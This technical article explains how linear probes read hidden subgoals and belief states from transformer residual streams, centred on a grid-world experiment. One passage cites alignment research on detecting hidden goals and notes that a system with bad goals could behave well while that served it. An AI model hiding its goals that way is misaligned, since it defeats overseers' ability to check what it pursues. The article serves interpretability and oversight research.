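# Linear probes for hidden subgoals in next-token predictors

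## Background on residual streams, subgoals and linear probes

A linear probe for hidden subgoals is a simple classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations and outputs a guess about what an agent is currently trying to do. The network is a next-token predictor, trained on long records of the agent's behaviour to predict each step from the steps before it. The records don't include the agent's aims. If such a weak classifier can still recover those aims from the activations, training for prediction has probably produced an estimate of them inside the network, although other explanations need to be ruled out.

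The central example is a small experiment from *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025). Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues trained a network at Google on recordings of agents walking between coloured squares on a grid, then used a linear probe to read which squares an agent was heading for.

### Predicting the next step

An autoregressive model assigns a probability to every possible next item in a sequence, given the items so far. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the usual formal definition of a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the next token xᵢ. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. During training, the optimiser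 changes the weights slightly to raise the probability that the model gives to the token that actually came next at each position in the data. It minimises the cross-entropy, which is the sum of −ln p over all these tokens.

The tokens in this procedure can be words, moves in a board game, or an agent's observations and actions. For a board game, there is one token for each square where a player can put a piece. In the data of Kobayashi and colleagues, each record runs o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on, where o is an observation and a is the agent's action in response. Their model is trained mainly to predict the next action, and a separately weighted loss term trains it to predict the next observation. The agent that produced a record is the demonstrator, and the pretrained model that predicts the record is the base model.

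### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, and so is the grid-world model. For each position in the sequence, a transformer keeps one long vector of numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in:

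e(l, t) = e(l−1, t) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here e(l, t) is the vector for time step t after layer l. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) still uses essentially the same equations, for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

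Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes to it stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. Layers read from the stream by linear projection, taking weighted sums of its entries after a rescaling step. A linear probe reads the stream with the same kind of operation, which is one reason to care whether information is linearly readable and not just present in some other form.

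The activations for one sequence therefore form a grid, with layers along one side and time steps along the other. "Layer 4 at time step 10" refers to the residual stream vector at the tenth step, after four layers have added to it. Layer 0 is the embedding, before any layer has acted. Attention in these models reaches only backwards, so the vector at step 10 can depend only on steps 1 to 10. The model has more evidence about the demonstrator at later time steps, and more computation has been applied to that evidence at higher layers. Training a probe at each point of the grid can separate these two effects.

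### Subgoals and options

A subgoal is an intermediate aim that helps someone reach a larger goal. For example, someone travelling to a distant city may first need a taxi to the station. To get one, they look for their phone, open an app, type an address and walk down to the street. Once the taxi arrives, they move on to another subgoal. A camera in the hallway would record what they did but not the subgoal, so the subgoal is a latent variable, one that affects the data but does not appear in it.

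Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward, has a related formal concept called an "option". *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a course of action with three components: a policy for choosing actions, a condition for stopping, and a set of situations in which the option is available. The paper's option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob, stops when the door is open, and is available only where there is a door. Hierarchical reinforcement learning combines such courses of action into longer behaviour.

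Strictly, an option, or abstract action, is a way of behaving, and a subgoal is what the behaviour is meant to achieve. Kobayashi and colleagues use "subgoal" and "abstract action" interchangeably because every abstract action in their environments consists of moving towards a particular subgoal. This isn't a problem there, but it would be in a setting where two different routines serve the same subgoal, because a probe could then detect the routine without detecting the subgoal.

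### The linear probe

The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, in which Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer in image-classification networks. They compare these probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the vector of activations, so each label's score before the softmax is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Training changes only the matrix W and the vector b and leaves the network unchanged.

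In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on held-out pictures fell almost without interruption, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. Deeper layers put information about the picture into a form that a linear probe can use more easily. They cannot add information about the picture, because each layer computes its output from its input, a limit that information theory formalizes as the data processing inequality. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference in form with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the file's raw bytes. Both contain the same information, but a person could recognize the danger in time to escape only from the photograph. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how easily a linear readout can extract a fact, not whether the fact is present.

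Alain and Bengio also found that layers with random weights can help a probe. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, probe error dropped from 8% to 2% across the layers. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything, unless probes on an untrained network are much less accurate.

Alain and Bengio used the classes that the networks were trained to output as their probe labels, but noted that a probe could test for any factor of interest. A subgoal probe extends their method by using labels that the base model never received. Trained linear readouts are now routine. Lombardo and colleagues fitted one at every layer of eight language models, using each model's own final prediction as the target. In the two largest models, the readout ranked the eventual token first about 20% of the time from layer 1 onwards, while the model's own unembedding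 matrix, applied to the same early vectors, recovered almost nothing. Information can be present in the residual stream for many layers before it takes the form that the output step needs.

### Probes of game-playing models

Research on the board game Othello extended probing from image classifiers to sequence models of behaviour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on the larger dataset of 20 million games, the model made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white.

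Linear probes did badly, with an error that never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. Small nonlinear networks used as probes on the same activations got the error down to 1.7%, but their error stayed above 25% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the state of the board, but not in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned the second half of that conclusion in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They probed the same model and changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. Linear accuracy at the best layer rose from 75% to 99.6%. Whether "my" discs are black depends on whose move it is, so the translation between the two labellings reverses every turn, and a weighted sum cannot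 perform that reversal. A failed linear probe may therefore mean only that the experimenter picked the wrong labels. This risk is greater for subgoals than for Othello, because there are many reasonable ways to divide up behaviour.

Both teams also checked whether the model used what the probe had found. Nanda and colleagues pushed the residual stream in the direction their probe associated with "mine" or "yours" to flip one disc in the model's internal board, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors, against 2.72 without the push. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) counts the Othello results as support for the view that language models can acquire world models, meaning internal mappings of the system behind their data.

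An Othello board is still a much easier target than a subgoal. The list of moves determines the position exactly, so a short program can compute it. In the larger dataset the moves were also random legal ones, so there was no player's intention to find. A toy experiment by Andreas tests for something closer to a subgoal. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both. He trained a small recurrent network (an older design than the transformer) on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote them. From the network's activations at the fifth token, a linear classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles. Like a subgoal, the author's type is a hidden property of the agent who produced the data, but unlike a subgoal, it stays the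 same for the whole document.

### Three meanings of "the model's goal"

Andreas pointed out that his toy network could infer that an author was of type A and continue the article accordingly, but was not itself a type A author and, across many samples, had no coherent set of beliefs. This distinction matters for every later result. The phrase "the model's goal" conflates at least three things.

The demonstrator's subgoal belongs to the agent in the recording. If the base model represents it, it does so because the subgoal helps with prediction. Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, describes such goals as latent explanations, which an observer has to infer because nobody wrote them down. Kobayashi and colleagues probe for goals of this kind in a grid world.

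A model can also have a subgoal of its own when it acts. Murphy calls this an internal action, in which the agent selects a goal, keeps it for a while and then declares it finished. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that moves through a grid, one step at a time, towards a target it can see. The study uses probes to look for the model's estimate of the target's location and the moves it plans.

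A standing goal would persist across tasks and characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, much of a model's apparent motivation belongs to the character. Anthropic's own summary, *persona selection model*, leaves open whether later training also gives the model goals beyond producing plausible text.

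Representing a demonstrator's subgoal and using a subgoal to act can overlap in practice. If someone feeds a base model's predicted actions back into the environment, the model stops forecasting a demonstrator and starts acting, and the activations that encoded the demonstrator's subgoal may now help choose the model's own moves. This needs to be tested, because a probe trained on recordings does not establish it and is even weaker evidence of standing goals.

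### Why anyone wants to read subgoals

Subgoals are useful partly because they make behavior easier to explain. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) points out that a human observer can make little sense of the forces at a robot's joints but can follow and correct a subgoal such as "reach the stairs". A reading of the current subgoal also helps predict the next twenty actions, not only the next one.

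The other motive is to check what goals a system has. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and a system with bad goals could behave well for as long as that served them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that detecting goals that would otherwise go unnoticed is a key aim of alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. But they doubt that probes can measure goals objectively. Their running example is a mouse in a maze, which may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The same movements fit all three descriptions, and a classifier trained on examples will reflect whichever one its makers chose.

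This problem is worse with language models than with animals. Feeding and fleeing are safe guesses for an animal's goals, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that nobody is sure which drives, if any, to attribute to a language model, so an investigator has to guess at its beliefs and goals together. A grid world avoids much of this problem because the experimenters set the demonstrator's subgoals and therefore have a correct label for every time step. Rajcic and Søgaard's objection still applies to the choice of labels, because a probe whose only possible outputs are "blue" and "red" cannot show that the agent was pursuing something else.

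## Why a model trained on one-step prediction might represent subgoals

A base model's training loss depends only on the probabilities it gives to the next item, so any reason to expect subgoals in its activations has to come from the prediction task. The demonstrator's next action depends on its subgoal, so a predictor that estimates the subgoal from the behaviour so far will do better, on average, than one that ignores it.

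### The best prediction is a weighted average

Suppose an agent at a junction is heading for either a blue square or a red one, and nothing so far shows which. Agents heading for blue turn left here 90% of the time, and agents heading for red turn left 20% of the time. The best forecast for "left" is the average of the two, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. In general:

p(aₜ | history) = Σ_g p(g | history) × p(aₜ | g, history)

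Here aₜ is the next action, g ranges over the possible subgoals, and the history is everything recorded up to that point. The factor p(aₜ | g, history) describes how an agent with subgoal g behaves. The factor p(g | history) is the weight on subgoal g, and together these weights are the belief. The formula follows from the rules of probability alone, so it holds for any demonstrator with subgoals.

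If the agent turns left, Bayes' rule raises the probability of blue from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The best forecast for "left" at a second junction of the same kind is therefore 0.77. A predictor that still outputs 0.55 has an average loss about 0.11 nats higher (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). To remove that excess, training has to make the output depend on the earlier turn in the same way as the probability of blue does.

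The formula also shows that the belief is irrelevant when every subgoal leads to the same action, as in a corridor with one way forward. Even at a junction, many beliefs can produce the same forecast, because a belief over six subgoals contains five independent numbers and a forecast over four possible moves contains only three. Good prediction at a single step therefore doesn't require the whole belief.

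### What the training loss converges to

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) sets out the general theory. A program generates each training sequence by drawing a hidden parameter θ from a prior distribution, then drawing the sequence from the process that θ specifies. The network is trained on the sequences without access to θ. Its average loss is the cross-entropy between its distribution over sequences and the true overall distribution, Σ_θ P(θ) P(sequence | θ), and is lowest when the two are equal. The mixture formula above, with θ in place of g, gives the one-step predictions of that overall distribution. A network that reaches the minimum therefore predicts exactly as an ideal observer would, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

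Their simplest example is a coin of unknown bias. After t tosses with n heads, the ideal forecast for heads is (n + 1)/(t + 2). The order of the tosses is irrelevant, so "heads, tails" and "tails, heads" should lead to the same internal state. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its memory states in two dimensions. The states formed a lattice that closely resembled the theoretical one, with one point for each pair of counts. The counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to prediction. Training doesn't force the network's summary to be minimal, so the network may store more than it needs.

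*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) tested the theory on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, which involve repeated choices between options with unknown payoffs. The trained networks behaved like ideal Bayesian agents, and the internal structures of the two were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

The theory also covers predicting an expert's actions. The expert acts on its subgoal, so each recorded action is evidence about that subgoal. A network that acts for itself has no access to θ, so its own past actions are not evidence about θ, and Ortega and colleagues leave them out of its belief update. The base model of Kobayashi and colleagues learns from recordings, where it is correct to count actions as evidence. But if someone then feeds the model its own sampled actions, a left turn sampled by chance would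 shift its forecasts towards those for an agent heading for blue.

### Updating the belief when the subgoal changes

The coin keeps its bias for the whole sequence, but a demonstrator moves from one subgoal to the next. A belief about the current subgoal has to take account of both new evidence and the chance of a switch. The standard tool for this is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. For a demonstrator, the hidden state might combine its position and its subgoal. When an observer with belief η sees token x, the new belief is:

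η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

- η is a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state.
- T⁽ˣ⁾ is a matrix for the token x. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.
- **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator adds up the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾. The sum is the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand, and dividing by it makes the new belief add up to 1.

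Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the update with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point begins with a probability of 1/3 for each of the three states. Applying the formula gives the following:

| Tokens seen | Belief that the process is about to emit the fixed 0, the fixed 1, the random bit | Chance that the next token is 1 | If the next token is 0, chance that the one after is 1 |
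|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but completely different forecasts for the token after it. A predictor that kept only its current forecast would lose information it needs one step later. Shai and colleagues therefore expected a well-trained network to keep the whole belief, including the parts that don't affect the next-token forecast.

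### Finding beliefs in the residual stream

To test this, they trained small transformers on tokens from hidden Markov models they built themselves, so they could compute the exact belief for every input. They recorded the residual stream at every position and fitted a linear regression, belief ≈ We + c, where e is the residual stream vector, W is a matrix and c is a constant vector. This is a linear probe whose target is a probability distribution instead of a single label.

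The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise from Mess3 form a fractal inside it. The regression found a two-dimensional plane in the 64-dimensional final residual stream where the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

A regression with 64 input variables might produce the fractal by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. They repeated the fit at checkpoints during training and found that the fractal emerged gradually as the error fell. They also fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was similar. Finally, they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its link with the activations. The regression then mapped every input to the middle of the triangle.

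In Mess3, belief states with similar next-token forecasts are also close together, so the regression might be reading the forecast, which the final layer has to contain anyway. The second process, Random-Random-XOR, separates beliefs from forecasts. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which share the same next-token forecast. For every pair of belief states, Shai and colleagues measured the distance between their representations in the network. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for these distances much better (R² = 0.95) than distances between next-token forecasts did (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token.

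They found these beliefs only after joining the activations of all layers into one long vector, because no single layer represented them linearly. They explain the poor result at the final layer by arguing that only the forecast is needed there, so the network can merge beliefs with the same forecast before the output. A probe for subgoals can likewise fail on one layer when the information is spread over several. Joining layers also gives the regression many more inputs, so testing on held-out data becomes more important.

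The processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. For a board game or natural language, a full belief would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could store only a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the network used the beliefs to make its predictions.

### Later tests of the theory

The compression problem is less severe if a network can represent separate parts of the world separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five small hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. A joint belief over all combinations of their states needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only two each, or 10 in total. During training, the number of dimensions that held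 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10, and each process had its own subspace at right angles to the others. Results were similar in a larger network with enough dimensions to represent the joint belief.

When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, so that keeping a separate belief about each one lost information, the networks still began with separate beliefs and only later added dimensions. If models of behaviour have the same bias, the belief about a subgoal may occupy its own small subspace, which would suit a linear probe. But each belief in these processes corresponds one-to-one to a forecast, so this experiment, unlike the one on Random-Random-XOR, cannot distinguish beliefs from predictions.

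*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) tests how closely a small transformer can match the ideal observer. In one task, each sequence reveals a new random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs, one pair at a time. The ideal forecast for an unseen input gives equal probability to every output not yet used. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, so a model can't succeed by memorising them. The uncertainty in the transformer's forecasts, measured as entropy, differed from the ideal by 0.003 bits on average, compared with 1.85 bits for a similarly sized network without attention or recurrence.

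On hidden Markov models, the transformer's error was 0.000075 bits at the training length of 20 steps and 0.029 bits at 50 steps. However, the paper gives the training target for this task as the next symbol in one place and the hidden state in another. If it was the hidden state, the model was trained on the answer that a subgoal probe is meant to find, and the result shows only that a transformer can compute beliefs about the hidden state. The mapping task does not have this problem.

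The mixture formula itself appears in the activations studied by Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained transformers on sequences from a few hidden tasks, such as rolling one of three biased dice, and computed a "task vector" for each task, the average activation for that task minus the average over all tasks. In the middle layers, the residual stream was close to:

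average activation + Σ_k β_k × (task vector k) + a vector for the current token

The coefficients β_k are never negative and add up to 1, like probabilities. They closely followed the exact belief over tasks as evidence accumulated. Yan and colleagues then replaced the coefficients with random ones while the model ran, and the outputs moved towards the forecast implied by the new coefficients. The mismatch (KL divergence) fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. This is evidence that the model uses what it represents, and the 2024 study had no such evidence. However, these tasks stay fixed for a whole sequence, whereas subgoals change within one.

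The same geometry appeared in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts listed statements by one of three personas, and the coefficient for the correct persona rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128. This case has no exact belief to compare the coefficients with, so the match is only qualitative.

Their results also suggest that a probe trained on a fixed list of subgoals could give meaningless outputs when the demonstrator pursues an unfamiliar one, even if it reads the familiar ones well. When the training data contained many additional rare tasks, the models could handle tasks they had never seen, but they did so in a subspace nearly at right angles to the task vectors. In the Markov chain experiment, deleting the task-vector subspace removed everything the model had gained from context on its main tasks, but only 13% of the gain on new ones.

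### What the loss does not require

The theory describes what a perfect predictor outputs, but not how it stores the information. Nothing in the loss requires a linear format. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly, even though its belief states are not a linear function of its activations. The success of linear probes is therefore an empirical finding about the solutions gradient descent tends to reach, and it may not hold for a new architecture or dataset.

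A transformer may not need to store a belief, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens at every step and recompute what it needs. The recurrent networks of Ortega and colleagues, by contrast, carry everything from the past in one fixed-size memory and cannot recover information lost from it. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) define a belief state as a summary that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does. They point out that perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee that a transformer's final-layer vector is such a summary.

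They illustrate the gap with a transformer trained on next-token prediction of taxi routes through Manhattan. Its top prediction was always a legal turn. But when two different routes ended at the same intersection and had the same destination, it produced the same continuation in only 65% of cases. The rest of the best route depends only on the intersection and the destination, so a model with a compact belief would treat the two routes alike.

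Teoh and colleagues propose an extra training task. A small second network receives the transformer's final-layer vector and the actual next token, and must predict the transformer's next final-layer vector. If both this prediction and the next-token prediction are perfect, the final-layer vector must be a belief state, because one could generate the entire future from it by alternately drawing a token and updating the vector. In practice, the extra task helped only partly. The share of matching continuations rose from 65% to 71%, and the effective number of dimensions in the final-layer vectors fell from 160 to 53. On short stories, linear probes predicted tokens up to 20 steps ahead better from these vectors than from those of an ordinary model.

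Their theorem concerns the final layer, where the 2024 study had already found beliefs missing, so it does not rule out a belief in the middle layers. Yan and colleagues, however, found a model that kept the history itself instead of a short summary. They scattered a balanced string of brackets among random tokens and trained a transformer to predict the sequence. The running count of unclosed brackets left 58% to 84% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained, while the full list of brackets so far left only about 3%. A probe could still succeed on such a model, but that would not show that the model had condensed the history into a belief.

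### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

Shai and colleagues argue that a network must keep distinctions that are irrelevant to the next step because they may matter later. Attention weakens this argument, since a later position can go back to the original tokens. But attention also lets training favour storing these distinctions early. When a later position attends to an earlier one, the gradient of the later loss flows back into the earlier activations, so training can adjust what the model computes at step 10 to improve its prediction at step 30.

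In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named two explanations for information about the future in current activations. In "pre-caching", training leads the model to compute something that doesn't help the present prediction but will help later ones. In "breadcrumbs", what is most useful for the present prediction also happens to be useful later. To tell them apart, they used "myopic training", which blocks the gradients from later losses to earlier activations. The model can still read its earlier activations, but training can no longer shape them for later use. The rise in loss compared with normal training measures how much pre-caching matters.

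One synthetic task is very hard unless the model computes values in advance for later predictions. The inputs are random numbers, and the target is sometimes the current number and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The value of sin(10x) for the current number doesn't help predict the current target, but linear probes found it in the first layer of a normally trained two-layer transformer. When 30% of targets were sums, the normalised loss was 0.003 with normal training and 1.03 with myopic training, which doesn't optimise the computation at each position for later predictions. A model that always outputs zero had a loss of 1.26.

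On ordinary text, by contrast, myopic training raised the loss of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model only from 3.28 to 3.40, while a model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of access to earlier positions therefore came from breadcrumbs. Among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching was more important in larger ones.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) reports a much larger gap for tiny models trained on children's stories, whose loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without it. The two gaps are not directly comparable because the models and texts differ. Neither gap shows how much pre-caching a model of grid-world behaviour would learn.

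Rofin and colleagues identified a third mechanism, circuit sharing, which may matter more for subgoals. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so if training strengthens a computation because it is useful at some positions, the model performs it at the others as well. The researchers used Othello to separate the three effects, because some squares have no influence on which moves are legal next. Linear probes could still read those squares, but less accurately than the squares that did matter, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Tracing the training updates showed that pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to the model's representation of the irrelevant squares, with circuit sharing contributing more, while the gradient from the immediate prediction contributed nothing measurable.

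The next action depends on the subgoal at many steps, so computing the subgoal at those steps helps the model predict the action, even if it does not plan ahead. In a corridor, every subgoal leads to the same move. A probe should still be able to read the subgoal there because the model shares circuits across steps, though perhaps less accurately than at a junction. An experimenter can test this by measuring probe accuracy separately in corridors and at junctions.

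The demonstrator's next subgoal usually has no effect on the current action, so one-step training gives the model less reason to represent it. Evidence suggests that language models hold little information that is useful only for later predictions. Rofin and colleagues found that the features in Gemma 2 most associated with pre-caching were less useful for predicting later tokens than the features serving the immediate prediction. This result favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

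In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) copied activations from around a paragraph break in Gemma-2-9B's text into a blank prompt and let the model continue. The continuation's similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 for activations taken before the break and 0.48 for those taken at the break. A paragraph topic is only a loose analogue of a subgoal, but if the same pattern holds for subgoals, a probe should decode the current subgoal well and the next one poorly until the demonstrator is about to switch.

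## Setting up the experiment and training the probe

Testing whether a base model's activations contain a belief about the subgoal requires records in which the subgoal is known at every step. Kobayashi and colleagues made these records by building the world, the tasks and the demonstrator themselves.

### The grid-world task

The world is a 7 by 7 grid with four walls and eight coloured cells, numbered 0 to 7. The agent can move one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the grid does nothing. A task is a list of colours that the agent must step on in order. The episode ends when the agent completes the list, steps on a colour out of turn, or takes more than 100 steps.

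Each of the four subgoals is to visit two colours in order: 0 then 1, 2 then 3, 4 then 5, or 6 then 7. Each of the 16 training tasks is a sequence of three of these subgoals. For example, the task 0-1-4-5-2-3 consists of subgoal 0–1, then 4–5, then 2–3.

A program randomly places the colours, the walls and the agent at the start of every episode. There are about 7 × 10¹⁹ possible starting layouts, so the model can't succeed by memorising routes. Random placement also separates the subgoal from the direction of travel, because an agent heading for colour 4 may need to go left in one episode and up in the next.

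Each observation is a list of 637 zeros and ones that shows what occupies each cell and where the agent is. The environment also tracks which colours the agent has visited, but the observation doesn't include this, so the model can infer the agent's progress only from earlier steps.

### Recording the demonstrator

The grid-world demonstrator is a program that finds shortest paths by dynamic programming, which builds the best route to a destination using the best routes from nearby cells. Its policy is stochastic, so it can take different routes when several are equally short. Kobayashi and colleagues can also make it move at random with probability ε, but they set ε to zero except when testing the effect of this noise.

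Without random moves, the demonstrations contain unusually clear evidence. If an agent that has just started a new subgoal takes a step that isn't on any shortest path to colour 2, that one step rules out 2–3. Steps taken by a person, or by a robot with an imperfect controller, would leave more doubt.

The training records contain observations and actions but no rewards. The environment gives a reward of 1 for completing a task, but adding it to the records would not help identify the subgoal, because every grid-world demonstration succeeds and would end with the same 1.

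The records also omit the task list and the subgoal labels. If the input included the current label, the model could carry it along the residual stream and a probe would find it at layer 0, before any computation. The experimenters therefore use the labels only to train and score the probe.

### The base model

The base model is a transformer with six layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers per time step. Its layers contain roughly three million weights. Training minimises this loss over the recorded episodes:

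L = Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁ … oₜ) − λ ln p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁ … oₜ) ]

Here λ is the weight on predicting the next observation. Kobayashi and colleagues list λ values of 0 and 0.01 for the grid world.

The two terms overlap because a better estimate of the subgoal lowers both. The layout stays fixed during an episode, so the only uncertain part of the next observation is the agent's position, which depends on its next action. In practice, putting some weight on observations helped controllers steer the model towards subgoals later. With a very low weight, some models failed to learn a usable representation, although the researchers suspect that this is a quirk of their environment.

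They trained ten models, each with a different random seed, for 256,000 steps on batches of 1,024 records. Two networks with the same architecture and data can end up with different internal representations, so a probe result from a single network might be due to its starting weights. The published accuracies are means over the ten models.

### What a guesser would score

The list of training tasks determines how well someone could guess the subgoal without looking at the activations. Each subgoal comes first in four of the 16 tasks. If training draws the tasks equally often, a guess at the first subgoal is right 25% of the time. From then on there are only two candidates:

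| Current subgoal | Possible next subgoals |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | 4–5 or 6–7 |
| 2–3 | 0–1 or 6–7 |
| 4–5 | 0–1 or 2–3 |
| 6–7 | 2–3 or 4–5 |

The two candidates are equally common, so anyone who knows the previous subgoal can guess the next with 50% accuracy. Knowing earlier subgoals as well doesn't improve the guess. The 16 tasks are all the sequences of three subgoals that the table allows (4 × 2 × 2).

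If the three subgoals take equally long, the base rate for a whole episode is (25 + 50 + 50)/3, or about 42%. Guessing without knowing the previous subgoal would be right 25% of the time throughout, since all four subgoals are equally common in first, second and third place. A probe that scores 45% on second subgoals is therefore using some information, but possibly only about which subgoal came before.

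A stronger baseline uses the record but not the model. Each colour belongs to only one pair, so an agent that steps on colour 0 must be pursuing 0–1 until it reaches colour 1. A simple rule can track the last colour visited and, when that colour doesn't determine the subgoal, guess from the table. If all six legs of an episode take equally long, the rule is right (25 + 50 + 50 + 3 × 100)/6 ≈ 71% of the time. The best accuracies Kobayashi and colleagues report are about 50%, which is double the 25% baseline and somewhat above the 42% one, but well below 71%.

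These figures apply only to the training tasks. The researchers reserved a longer task, 0-1-2-3-4-5-6-7-0-1-2-3, for later reinforcement learning, and the table excludes every change of subgoal in it. Guesses based on the table would be wrong after every change, so anyone probing recordings of the longer task needs new base rates.

### The probe

At each time step t and layer l, the probe turns the residual stream vector e(l, t) into a probability for each subgoal g:

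p(gₜ = g | e(l, t)) = softmax(Uₗ e(l, t))_g

Written as a 256 by 4 array, the matrix Uₗ has one column for each of the four subgoals and 1,024 weights in total. The probe has no constant term. Adding the same vector to all four columns would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only 768 of the weights are free. The probe has no memory and receives the vector for only one time step, so any information it uses about earlier steps must already be in that vector.

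Training adjusts Uₗ to minimise the cross-entropy, −Σₜ ln p(gₜ | e(l, t)), where gₜ is the true subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues trained each probe for 8,000 steps on batches of 512 records, or about four million records if none repeat. They used a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

They fitted a separate probe at each layer from 0 to 6. Layer 0 contains only the current observation, so its probe has no access to the agent's route. They repeated the procedure on copies of the base model saved after 16,000, 32,000, 64,000, 128,000 and 256,000 training steps. Seven layers, five checkpoints and ten seeds make 350 combinations, which is practical because each probe is tiny and one pass through the base model yields the activations for every layer.

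The researchers report this probe only for the grid world. In their other environment, which has a simulated four-legged "ant" robot, the base model is recurrent and the evidence about subgoals comes from controllers.

### Choosing the label at a switch

When an agent completes subgoal 0–1 by stepping on colour 1, that step could be labelled with the subgoal it has just finished or the one it is about to start. The new subgoal is the consistent choice because the model's task at step t is to predict aₜ, which the new subgoal governs. But the record does not yet show which of the two candidates for the new subgoal is correct, so even a perfect readout would be right only half the time at this step. The old subgoal would be trivial to predict because the agent is standing on that subgoal's last colour.

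Two random cells on this grid are 4.7 moves apart on average, so six legs take about 28 steps, ignoring detours. Two of those steps are switches, and labelling them with the old subgoal would raise the best achievable accuracy by three to four percentage points without any change in the model. An indexing error that pairs each activation with the previous step's label would have the same effect.

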